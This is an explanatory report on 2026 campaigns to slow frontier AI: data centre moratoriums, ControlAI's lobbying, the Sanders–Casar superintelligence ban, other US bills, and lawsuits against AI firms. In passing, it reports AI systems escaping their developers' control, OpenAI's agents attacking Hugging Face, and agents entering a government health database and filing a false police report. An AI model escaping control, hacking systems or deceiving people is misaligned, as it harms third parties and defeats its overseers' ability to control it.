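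Sanders's bill is meant to appeal to both sides. Developers who build data centres after the moratorium would have to pay prevailing wages and use registered apprenticeships and project labour agreements, which set terms with unions before work begins. Construction unions want these terms, but the bill would first stop their members' work on data centres until Congress passed the other laws. Unions that fear automation have less to lose from the delay.

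### How much computing power the opposition has held up

*Made in China, Fueled by the Gulf* (TechInsights, April 2026) put the largest technology companies' investment in data centres in 2026 at nearly $700 billion. The $198 billion of projects blocked or delayed in the first half of the year equals 28% of that, but this percentage overstates the opposition's effect. The $198 billion includes the full value of delayed campuses that would take years to build, while the investment figure covers a single year. Blocked projects alone were worth an estimated $56 billion, or about 8% of the year's investment, and some of them may go ahead elsewhere.

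SemiAnalysis found about 21 gigawatts of projects in areas with local moratoriums, but expected only three projects, totalling 2.3 gigawatts, to be late, Tom's Hardware reported. The capacity it expected to be late is equivalent to about 6% of the 38 gigawatts it forecast would come online in 2027.

Most of the other projects already had legal protection or did not need the suspended approval until after the moratorium ended. Some moratoriums had no project to stop. Harpersville and Independence County adopted theirs before anyone had proposed a data centre there, and Superior adopted one after Google announced a data centre across the state line in Minnesota, where the city's rules don't apply.

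The SemiAnalysis figure may be too low as a measure of the whole movement. It leaves out the Texas pause and individual refusals in places without a moratorium, such as Tucson. It also cannot include sites that developers never proposed because they expected a fight. SemiAnalysis sells forecasts to people who invest in the industry, which gives it a reason to be optimistic but also a reason to be accurate.

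Cutting data centre construction by a given percentage would not slow frontier AI by the same percentage, because a firm short of chips can choose what to give up. It may limit customers' use of its current models to protect the training of the next one. It could also take chips away from safety research, which would leave safety campaigners worse off.

Local opposition has a better chance of affecting data centres due in 2028 than those due in 2027. Barkin and colleagues found that builders had already started on about three quarters of the capacity due in the 20 largest states in 2027, but on little of the 62 gigawatts expected nationwide in 2028. Texas accounts for nearly 30% of the 2028 total. If Abbott's pause on environmental permits had delayed every Texas project due that year by the full eight weeks, the average delay across all American projects due in 2028 would have been less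 than two and a half weeks.

Gina Hinojosa, who defeated Abbott, promised a moratorium until the legislature protects household bills, gives communities a say and ends tax incentives for data centres. A freeze from January until new rules took effect in late summer would last about seven months. On the same assumption, it would delay the average American project due in 2028 by about two months. That is an upper limit, since many projects would not need a permit during the freeze. It would still delay the supply of computing power more than all the local moratoriums have so far. The legislature could end the freeze by meeting her conditions, none of which concern AI safety.

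## Lobbying legislators to ban superintelligence

Some campaigners ask legislators to outlaw superintelligence, whereas a data centre moratorium can slow AI only indirectly, by limiting computing power. ControlAI, a nonprofit founded and run by Andrea Miotti, has lobbied British politicians about superintelligence since late 2024 and has more recently approached legislators in Canada, Germany and the United States.

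### How ControlAI recruits politicians

Miotti believes most legislators have never heard of superintelligence or its dangers, according to California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI*. ControlAI's staff therefore write to politicians they don't know, ask for a meeting and explain why some researchers think the technology could cause human extinction. They then ask each politician to sign a public statement, speak about the issue and eventually back a debate, amendment or bill. Members of the public can use ControlAI's online tool to write to their representatives.

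About three full-time staff ran ControlAI's British lobbying, starting with no contacts in Parliament. lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* reports that 125 politicians had signed by 5 May 2026, after more than 160 meetings. Ninety-three sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 in the devolved legislatures. lgonza belongs to a group that some of ControlAI's staff founded, and invited ControlAI to comment on a draft.

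Nearly half of the politicians who had not already signed the statement did so after a meeting. The emails were much less productive. ControlAI's British subscribers sent more than 10,000, which lgonza estimates led to five to ten signatures, or at least 1,000 emails per signature. PauseAI's leaders argue that politicians already get good briefings and need to hear from voters instead. Judging by these figures, they seem to be wrong if the aim is to collect signatures. But PauseAI cares more about what politicians do after a briefing, and signing a statement is easy for them.

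The statement warns that superintelligence would "compromise national and global security" and asks the government to keep its promise of "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". It does not ask for a ban, so a politician could sign it and want much less than ControlAI does. Luciana Berger, a Labour peer who leads the campaign in Parliament, told Ahmed (*Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, 2026) that success would include "serious and significant investment" in Britain's own AI capabilities, as well as guardrails on superintelligence. That investment could add another competitor to the AI race.

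Recruitment has also slowed. ControlAI passed 100 signatories in December 2025, about a year after it started, and gained roughly 25 more in the next five months. At the end of July, Ahmed still put the total at "more than 125". ControlAI may have run short of easily persuaded politicians, or its staff may have been busy elsewhere. Andrea (2026), in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*, describes a rapid expansion in Canada and Germany early that year. The lobbying in Canada led to parliamentary hearings, at which Miotti and the Future of Life Institute's Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre testified.

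### What the signatures led to in Britain

The House of Lords held two debates on superintelligence in January 2026, both of a kind that ends without a vote. Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, opened the first on 8 January by calling superintelligence "the most pressing issue facing humanity" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). On 29 January Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, from Labour, asked what plans the government had for an international moratorium on developing it. He began by thanking ControlAI for its support (Parallel Parliament, 2026), so the group probably helped bring about that debate.

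In March the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. ControlAI helped draft the amendment, and 11 MPs co-sponsored it. It would have let a minister order data centres or AI systems to shut down in an emergency, such as one likely to cause large-scale loss of life. It would not have stopped firms from building dangerous systems. The Commons had not considered the amendment when lgonza wrote about it in May.

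Sobel went further on 8 September with a bill to ban superintelligence. ControlAI drafted it, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI as ‘toolkit’ developed*. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* would prohibit firms from developing, deploying or operating such systems in Britain, and create powers to monitor and control AI development. Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill. They also asked him to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek an international agreement, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). The group was about three quarters as large as the group at Westminster that had signed the milder statement by May.

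The letter came at a good time for ControlAI, because Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic on the day Sobel introduced the bill. The government still refused, saying the bill was not the right approach. It was exploring other interventions, according to BriefTea's *UK lawmakers urge Andy Burnham to ban superintelligent AI*. Parliament scheduled the bill's second reading for 13 November. But bills without government backing have little chance of becoming law, and their sponsors often use them to draw attention to an issue, as MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) notes.

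The government's position had barely moved all year. In February a minister told the Lords that the government would legislate "where necessary", but without "stifling innovation" (Westminster Brief, 2026). In July ministers were promoting a "regulation for growth Bill" alongside the work of the AI Security Institute (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Burnham gave the AI minister a seat at cabinet meetings, which Berger called significant. This is weak evidence of ControlAI's influence, since a minister could use that seat to promote the industry as easily as to restrain it. Parliament's human rights committee also called for a comprehensive AI bill in September, but because it was worried about threats to human rights and gaps in existing law (The News International, *UK Parliament urges comprehensive AI bill to tackle human rights threats*, 2026).

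ControlAI has mostly persuaded people who cannot make government policy. Its 93 signatories at Westminster included about 46 MPs, or 7% of the Commons. lgonza counted at least 530 ministerial meetings with AI companies and their supporters from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI.

lgonza is impressed by the speed of the campaign. Zero Hour, a small climate group that relied on pressure from constituents, took five and a half years to win over 246 politicians, so ControlAI recruited about twice as many a year. The more telling comparison may be with Friends of the Earth's campaign for a climate law, which began in 2005. It got 412 MPs to sign a motion, about nine times as many as ControlAI has, and Parliament passed the Climate Change Act in 2008. Around 200,000 people had written to their MPs, which fits PauseAI's view that voters matter.

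### PauseAI's volunteers in London and Brussels

PauseAI's British branch relies heavily on volunteers and spends about £100,000 a year. By its own account, it proposed a debate on AI safety that MPs held in December 2025, sent all of them a memo beforehand and drafted some of the speeches. It has also suggested that companies should tell the AI Security Institute about cyberattacks that use AI in new ways, and it wants a law making developers liable for harm. These two measures would be easier to pass than a ban, but they would not stop anyone from training a larger model.

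More than 60 politicians signed PauseAI's 2025 letter to Demis Hassabis, about half as many as have signed ControlAI's statement. But Google later made a change that matched what the letter asked for, though not necessarily because of it, while the British government has made no comparable change in line with ControlAI's statement.

Brando Benifei helped steer the European Union's AI law through the European Parliament. At PauseAI's conference there in February 2026, he suggested extending the law's accompanying code of practice to models that companies use only internally. This could matter a great deal if companies don't release their strongest models. PauseAI hopes to help Benifei make this change, but its lobbying in Brussels has so far produced contacts and no new rules.

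### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In the United States, ControlAI had briefed 18 members of Congress and the staff of more than 90 congressional offices by spring 2026. There is no public evidence that the briefings led to the bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced on 3 September. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence is a more likely influence, since Sanders had quoted it in his data centre bill. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* called Sanders the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban.

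Sanders and Casar gave other reasons for a ban in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Sanders' office. They pointed to AI systems that had recently escaped their developers' control and hacked other companies. They also noted that Meta had promised to "stop development" and OpenAI to "halt further development" if their models became too dangerous to operate safely, and that Anthropic had made a similar commitment in 2023. They complained that none of the three had taken meaningful steps to keep these promises. Under their bill, the companies would no longer decide for themselves whether to stop.

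The ban would apply to any system that meets either of the sponsors' two definitions of superintelligence. The sponsors changed the wording between the summary they published on 3 September (Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*) and the bill they introduced on 23 September (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*).

| | Summary, 3 September | Bill, 23 September |
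|---|---|---|
| Definition by ability | Can "match or exceed" humans across a broad range of domains or tasks | Beats humans in most domains or tasks |
| Definition by danger | Can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government | Can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity |
| Systems covered by the pause | "Advanced AI", with no threshold | Those trained on 10^25 or more operations |

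The superintelligence ban proposed by Casar and Sanders would be permanent. A pause on advanced AI would start immediately and end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Firms would then need a charter to build or sell advanced systems. They would have to submit plans before development and get approval before releasing a model to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

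The pause could last a long time, because new federal rules often take more than a year. The Department of Homeland Security opened about three months after Congress created it in 2002, but it took over existing agencies. A president who disliked the pause could end it early by calling the new department fully staffed and issuing weak rules, while a Senate that refused to confirm the department's leaders might prolong the pause.

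People who broke the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk describes as a legal action that dissolves a company and cancels its charter. By comparison, California's SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation. In the two-firm example, the threat of dissolution would make the penalty for racing much larger than the gain, so an American firm would be better off stopping even if it expected its rivals to continue.

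The bill would not bind foreign companies, but it would commit the United States to seeking international agreements, working with allies and using export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world. The pause at home would begin whether or not other countries agreed.

### Whether the ban would cover existing models

The words "match or exceed" in the sponsors' summary set a low bar for superintelligence, because a system that only equalled humans across many tasks would meet it. Most researchers would call such a system artificial general intelligence (AGI). On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released Astra, a model that company president Greg Brockman said could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios. If he was right, Astra already fit the summary's description of superintelligence.

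The later wording is narrower, but what either version covers depends largely on which humans the model is compared with. Suppose a model at least matches an average adult at 70 out of 100 mental tasks, beats that adult at 60 of them, and beats the best specialist at ten. If courts compared it with an average adult, the September summary would probably cover it, because 70 tasks look like a broad range, and the introduced bill would cover it because 60 is most of 100. If they compared it with the best specialists, neither version would cover it. Specifying which humans to compare the model with would therefore make more difference than dropping the word "match". The Future of Life Institute avoids this problem by requiring a system to outperform all humans.

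OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". If Brockman was using that definition, the introduced bill might also cover Astra. That would depend on how much of human thinking courts decided economic work makes up.

The bill also includes a much broader ban on any system that shows even one of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics". The first is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, as quoted in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). Others include the ability to deceive humans, to help design weapons of mass destruction and to get around restrictions in order to hack into computers. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, even for use inside a company.

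The bill's sponsors said in September that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can hack into computers. Reason points out that, by the sponsors' own account, the bill would outlaw models already in use. METR's November assessment of Anthropic supports this objection, estimating that the company's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, mostly because AI was helping with the research. The objection to the precursor ban is stronger than the objection to the definition of superintelligence because it does not depend on what "human" means.

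Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs. The bill may spare small, specialised systems, but its precursor ban would probably cover the leading chatbots, and supporters would do better to defend this as the bill's purpose. If the last safe point to stop is when a model can do AI research, a ban that applied only to superintelligence would come too late.

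### The objections and the sponsors' replies

Reason, a libertarian magazine, also objects that the bill punishes companies for what a system could do rather than for harm it has done. The bill's sponsors compare its penalties to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, which are illegal to build even if they are never used. The comparison is a good answer for a system that could kill millions of people, but inspectors can recognise a nuclear weapon much more easily than a model's capacity to deceive.

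The criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. Developers can't be sure what a large model can do until they have trained it, so the threat of prison might deter them from training models much less capable than those the sponsors fear. Supporters of a pause would welcome that caution, but it would also discourage safety researchers from building and studying dangerous models.

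Some critics, including people in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. Casar replied that letting companies rely on their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry", Roll Call reported. This argument supports regulating American firms but does not address the worry that Chinese firms would continue. Sanders urged President Trump to negotiate limits with Xi Jinping, who was visiting Washington that week. Trump had just told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", so an agreement looked unlikely.

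The bill also divided people who worry about superintelligence. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the risk seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". He had earlier called for an enforceable deal between Trump and Xi. Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). They included Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, who said an existential catastrophe was the "most likely outcome" of the current path. They asked for a binding ban, which goes much further than the July petition that more than 1,000 of their colleagues signed.

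### Three bills with less sweeping powers

Other members of Congress want to regulate frontier AI without banning it. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July with four cosponsors from both parties. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that they turned part of their June discussion draft into a bill in seven weeks. The original bill required large developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports, according to Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Trahan has since revised it.

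Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which supports the bill, said in a statement published by Capitol Releases that he looks forward to a "competitive market of independent verifiers". Competition might produce better tests, but it could also reward the most lenient auditors if developers choose and pay their own.

Transformer compared the revised FRONTIER Act with two other proposals in its December 2026 article *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The table compares them with the Sanders and Casar bill.

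| Proposal | Sponsor or backers | Power over models | Power over the growth of capabilities | Stage in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders and Casar | Approval before release; permanent ban on some systems | Immediate pause | Introduced in September |
| FRONTIER Act | Trahan; Obernolte on the July version | Can block dangerous models | None | Introduced in July, since revised |
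| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Approval before release | None | Proposed; not law |
| SAFE AI Act | One Republican among its backers | Can block dangerous models | Can require limits on how fast capabilities grow | Discussion draft |

Schiff's MONITOR Act would give the government more control over releases than the FRONTIER Act, because companies would need permission to release every advanced model. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government could intervene against a dangerous model, but no binding federal safety standards would specify in advance what developers must do. Neither power would necessarily slow development, since companies could still use unreleased models for their own research.

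The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what supporters of pacing want. It would limit the growth of capabilities and put government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could see models the public never sees. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which might have covered the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. But most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. If the length of tasks that models can complete kept doubling every four months, it would grow about 23-fold in that time (2^4.5 ≈ 23).

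These proposals will lapse if they have not passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control Congress, but Trump can veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of both chambers, so any strong AI law will probably need Republican votes.

Casar now suggests a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone, which he thinks some Republicans might support. Even a bill this narrow will be hard to write. His September bill mentions recursive self-improvement once and doesn't define it. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's new code, so a ban on all AI help with AI research would forbid the way programmers now work. If the ban covered only fully automated research, a company could avoid it by having one person approve each step.

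## Lawsuits against the AI firms

Congress has passed none of the bills to restrain frontier AI, so some campaigners have turned to existing laws. Their best result came from charity law, which gave two state officials a say in OpenAI's future.

### Why OpenAI needed permission to change

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit incorporated in Delaware and based in San Francisco. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary to take outside investment. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary, and a cap limited investors' profits. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a company that must balance a stated public purpose against profit. The nonprofit would receive shares but give up control.

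Shareholders can sue a company's directors for wasting its assets. A charity has no shareholders, so American states let the attorney general sue on the public's behalf if its directors use its assets for something other than its stated purpose. OpenAI's purpose as a charity was to make sure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and control of its subsidiary was one of its most valuable assets. Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, had authority because OpenAI was incorporated there. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had authority because the charity operated and held assets in his state.

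In 2024 the consumer group Public Citizen twice asked Bonta to examine OpenAI's nonprofit status, the second time citing evidence from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, according to Public Citizen's *New Musk Lawsuit Provides Evidence that OpenAI Has Abandoned its Nonprofit Mission*. Two larger efforts followed in April 2025. The open letter *Not For Private Gain*, whose signatories included former OpenAI employees, law professors, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, asked both attorneys general to stop the plan and keep the nonprofit in control. A coalition of more than 50 Californian nonprofits wanted Bonta to have the nonprofit's assets valued in full and transferred to an independent charity. California had done something similar in the 1990s, when the health insurer Blue Cross became a for-profit company and new health foundations received about $3 billion.

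On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. Its chair, Bret Taylor, said the board decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the offices of the two attorneys general. AI firms have seldom credited outside pressure so openly, though Taylor did not name either campaign.

OpenAI still planned to remove the profit cap, and the critics kept objecting. On 28 October Bonta signed an agreement with the company, and Jennings said she would not oppose the restructuring. The table compares the main demands with the terms.

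| Demand | Made by | Terms of October 2025 | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the nonprofit in control | *Not For Private Gain* | The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and can remove the company's directors | Yes, on paper |
| Put the mission ahead of profit | *Not For Private Gain* | Directors must consider only the mission on safety and security, but may weigh profit on other matters | Partly |
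| Keep the cap on investors' profits | *Not For Private Gain* | No cap | No |
| Make the charity's board independent | Both | Within a year, at least two Foundation directors must not sit on the company's board | Barely |
| Transfer the charity's assets at full value to a separate charity | Nonprofit coalition | The Foundation keeps about 26% of the company, then worth roughly $130 billion | No |

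When the restructuring took effect, all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, which makes the Foundation's control over the company less meaningful. The exception was Zico Kolter, who chairs the Foundation's safety and security committee. That committee can stop the release of a model even if OpenAI's own risk rules would allow it. This power could slow OpenAI's releases, but not necessarily its training of models for internal use.

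The attorneys general had unusual leverage because OpenAI was in a hurry to restructure. The investment firm SoftBank could have cut its planned investment by $10 billion if OpenAI had not done so by the end of 2025, so the officials could win concessions without winning a lawsuit. The campaign changed who governs OpenAI, but it may also have helped the company grow faster, because the officials' approval made it easier to raise money for more computing power.

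### Musk's suit

Musk, who had helped found and fund OpenAI, sued it in 2024, alleging that it had betrayed its charitable purpose. He already owned a rival, xAI, and OpenAI (2025) brought counterclaims against him and xAI. In March 2025 a federal judge refused to block OpenAI's restructuring before the trial, but offered to hold the trial early.

Although the trial was held early, it came months after OpenAI had restructured. The jury threw out Musk's suit, ArcaMax reported, which left the October 2025 terms in place. ArcaMax also quoted a letter citing California's self-dealing rules, which set out how a charity must approve a deal that benefits its own directors. Some critics evidently still think charity law can be used against OpenAI. A victory for Musk would have weakened one frontier firm and helped another, so it would not necessarily have slowed frontier AI development.

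### The suit to freeze five firms

On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the child safety group Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in a San Francisco court. The four nonprofits asked the court to stop the race to develop frontier AI. In September the Alliance's leader had wanted something milder than Bernie Sanders's bill, but the group now sought an immediate freeze. Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, leads the legal team. Tyler Whitmer, who helped to organise *Not For Private Gain*, is also on the team.

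The plaintiffs rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a court stop business practices that are unlawful or unfair. A practice can count as unlawful because it breaks some other law, so the plaintiffs do not need a statute about AI. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices they object to:

- recursive self-improvement
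- developing AGI or superintelligence
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

The plaintiffs argue that these practices create a public nuisance, meaning a serious and unreasonable interference with the health, safety or property of a whole community. Courts have usually applied the concept to problems such as polluted water or dangerous buildings. It fits the hacking claims fairly well, because AI agents have already entered computer systems without permission. It is much harder to apply to superintelligence, which does not exist yet and so has not harmed anyone.

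To bridge that gap, the plaintiffs use the executives' own warnings. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes the heads of the defendant firms on the dangers of AI and cites a securities filing in which Anthropic doubted that the whole insurance industry could cover a catastrophic AI incident. Courts generally let plaintiffs use a company's own statements against it, and the firms would struggle to argue that their leaders don't understand the subject.

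The firms' warnings are better evidence that they knew about a danger than that the danger is imminent. One of the quotations from Sam Altman is from 2015, and companies preparing to sell shares have a legal reason to list everything that might go wrong. Using the warnings in court could also backfire, because if candour about risk helps opponents win, company lawyers will tell executives to say less, and the public will learn less about the danger.

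The plaintiffs therefore also describe recent incidents. They say that the July attack on Hugging Face involved hundreds of OpenAI's agents and that OpenAI took days to notice it. They also allege that AI agents gained access to an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. These incidents show that the firms do not fully control their models, but not that they are unable to control them well enough. *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) makes this distinction, noting that people use aircraft and medicines whose behavior they cannot fully predict. It finds the evidence of danger substantial but the case for a freeze much harder to win.

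According to Hetzscholdt, the plaintiffs want to bar the firms from developing or deploying any system more capable than their most advanced ones on the day of the suit. They also want to stop AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research into more capable AI. The order would not need any firm's agreement, unlike a conditional pause, and it would apply wherever the five firms train their systems, unlike the city pause that protesters requested in September.

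The order's effect could depend on whether the court counted unreleased models when deciding which were "most advanced". OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly kept stronger models unreleased. If those counted, the two firms could release them and still comply. If only public models counted, the firms might have to stop work on systems they had already built.

By 13 November no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled, Bot Mutiny reported.

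### Suits over harm to ChatGPT's users

State attorneys general have mostly sued over ChatGPT's effects on its users. On 1 June 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Altman personally. His office had opened a criminal investigation after reviewing ChatGPT's conversations with the gunman in a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October. All but Arizona have Republican attorneys general, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

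| | Florida | Eight states | Four nonprofits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants | OpenAI and Altman | OpenAI | Five firms |
| Law | Florida's consumer protection law | Each state's consumer protection law | California's Unfair Competition Law |
| Main complaint | OpenAI misled the public about safety and endangered children | The same, including that ChatGPT feeds delusions and gives dangerous medical advice | Catastrophic risk and loss of control |
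| Limit sought on development | No new models without outside oversight | In some suits, no self-improving models unless OpenAI can show they share human values | Nothing more capable than the models of 12 November |

Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the eight states want penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT. Consumer protection claims are easier to prove than a threat to humanity. A state has to show that OpenAI told the public its product was safe when it wasn't, and a jury can judge that from advertisements, internal messages and conversations with users.

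This approach has already worked against Meta. Newsroom America reports that a New Mexico jury imposed $375 million in penalties on the company for misleading the public about children's safety, and a judge later ordered another $567 million in relief. New Mexico has about 2.1 million people, and the eight states suing OpenAI have about 24 million. If those states won the same amount per resident, OpenAI would owe about $11 billion, slightly more than its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Penalties do not really scale with population, but the comparison suggests that OpenAI has to take these suits seriously.

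Private plaintiffs add to the cost. By February 2026 a San Francisco court was coordinating 12 cases that blame ChatGPT for psychological harm, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (2026), on the blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, unofficially counts around 80 injury and state suits in total and says they could push OpenAI towards bankruptcy. Bankruptcy would remove a competitor, but other firms could buy its chips and hire its researchers.

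In August 2026, two months after Florida sued, OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with more guardrails and parental controls. This was part of what Florida wanted. The suits probably contributed, although OpenAI has not said so and also faced pressure from parents and legislators.

OpenAI can respond to most of these claims by checking users' ages, changing how ChatGPT talks to people in distress and advertising it more carefully. It can do all this while training its next model. In the two-firm example, the suits raise the cost of selling an unsafe chatbot but add little to the penalty for racing.

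Florida went further on 28 September, when it asked for a temporary order to stop OpenAI from developing models without safeguards run by a third party. Its motion also asked the court to bar minors from ChatGPT, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. Uthmeier said that if Altman was serious about slowing down, he could "join our ask to the court". Altman could have accepted, since a judge can approve an order both sides want. OpenAI replied that it preferred policies for the entire industry, "not just one company". This position serves OpenAI's interests, but an order against OpenAI alone would not restrict its rivals.

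A company spokesman also pointed out that OpenAI had paused training its most capable models. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) describes the pause as already announced, so Florida's request for an order cannot have caused it.

### Standing, remedy and delay

Before a court considers whether a practice is illegal, it decides whether the plaintiff has standing, the right to bring the case. Since 2004 private plaintiffs under California's Unfair Competition Law have had to show that the practice cost them money or property, so fear of a future catastrophe is not enough. The four nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the dangers of the firms' models, as Swenson reported in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). In 2023 California's Supreme Court accepted that kind of loss from a doctors' association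 that had spent staff time responding to an insurer's policy. The firms will probably reply that warning people about AI is the plaintiffs' normal work. An attorney general represents the public and does not face this test, so Florida has a safer route to a court order than the nonprofits do.

The remedy is a bigger problem, because California judges may decline to apply the Unfair Competition Law when a case would require them to decide complex economic policy, such as whether to freeze a major industry. The firms may also argue that California has already chosen how to regulate frontier AI, through SB 53's disclosure rules. That argument is weaker than it sounds, because requiring a firm to publish a safety plan does not make everything else the firm does legal.

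The defendants are also likely to invoke free speech. Newsroom America expects OpenAI to argue that the First Amendment protects ChatGPT's output. The widow of a man killed in the Florida State shooting is already contesting that defence, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. The defence fits a claim about what a chatbot told someone better than a claim about agents breaking into a database.

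If the nonprofits won, the judge would have to decide whether each new model was "more capable" than the old ones, perhaps with help from an outside expert. A new model might be better at mathematics but worse at writing. Judges find it easier to hold a firm to standards it has set for itself. *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, published in Scientific American, describes an earlier suit, focused on Hawaii, that asked for this. An order against five firms would also not cover any Chinese developer.

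Florida's case against OpenAI shows how long the early stages can take. OpenAI moved it to federal court, arguing that it raised questions of federal law. Florida called this "frivolous" and an attempt at delay (Mealey's, *Florida Says Negligence Suit Belongs In State Court And OpenAI Knows It*, 2026). By mid-September a federal judge had sent the case back to state court (Dickerson, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*, 2026). Florida's motion to restrict new models was still pending in mid-November (Tuoi Tre News, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic hit with lawsuit seeking halt to frontier AI development*, 2026). If the length of tasks that models can complete was doubling every four months, it had by then grown by a factor of about two and a half since Florida first sued.

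Delay would also make the nonprofits' request harder to grant. If they won in November 2028, an order freezing capabilities at the level of November 2026 would require the firms to withdraw two years of products, which hospitals, businesses and governments might by then depend on. The plaintiffs could ask for a temporary order much sooner, but they would have to persuade a judge that they were likely to win. Delay helped the critics of OpenAI's restructuring because the company needed approval by a deadline, but the five firms can keep training while they wait for a ruling.

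Another lawsuit could make it harder for the firms to slow down voluntarily. It accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, according to Bot Mutiny, which cites CBS News. Even if the suit fails, it gives the firms' lawyers a reason to advise against a joint pause. A court-ordered freeze would largely avoid that legal risk, since the firms would be obeying a judge and would not need an agreement.

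## What firms and the White House conceded in autumn 2026

Two months before the nonprofits asked a court to freeze frontier AI, Dario Amodei asked his own industry to slow down. OpenAI then halted its most advanced training for 11 days, six companies signed a safety accord at the White House, and Anthropic delayed its next model. But earlier in the year, Anthropic had dropped a promise to pause.

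### February: Anthropic drops a promise

Anthropic's September 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy set out levels of AI capability and the safeguards each required. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic had promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The promise did not depend on what competitors did, so in the two-firm example Anthropic had committed to stop even if its rival raced.

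On 24 February 2026 the company replaced the policy with a version without this promise. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons: its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, safety rules had little support in Washington, and a company might find it impossible to achieve some of the strictest safeguards alone, such as protecting a model from the best state hackers. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The company also cited "heightened competition" in a statement that Firstpost relayed.

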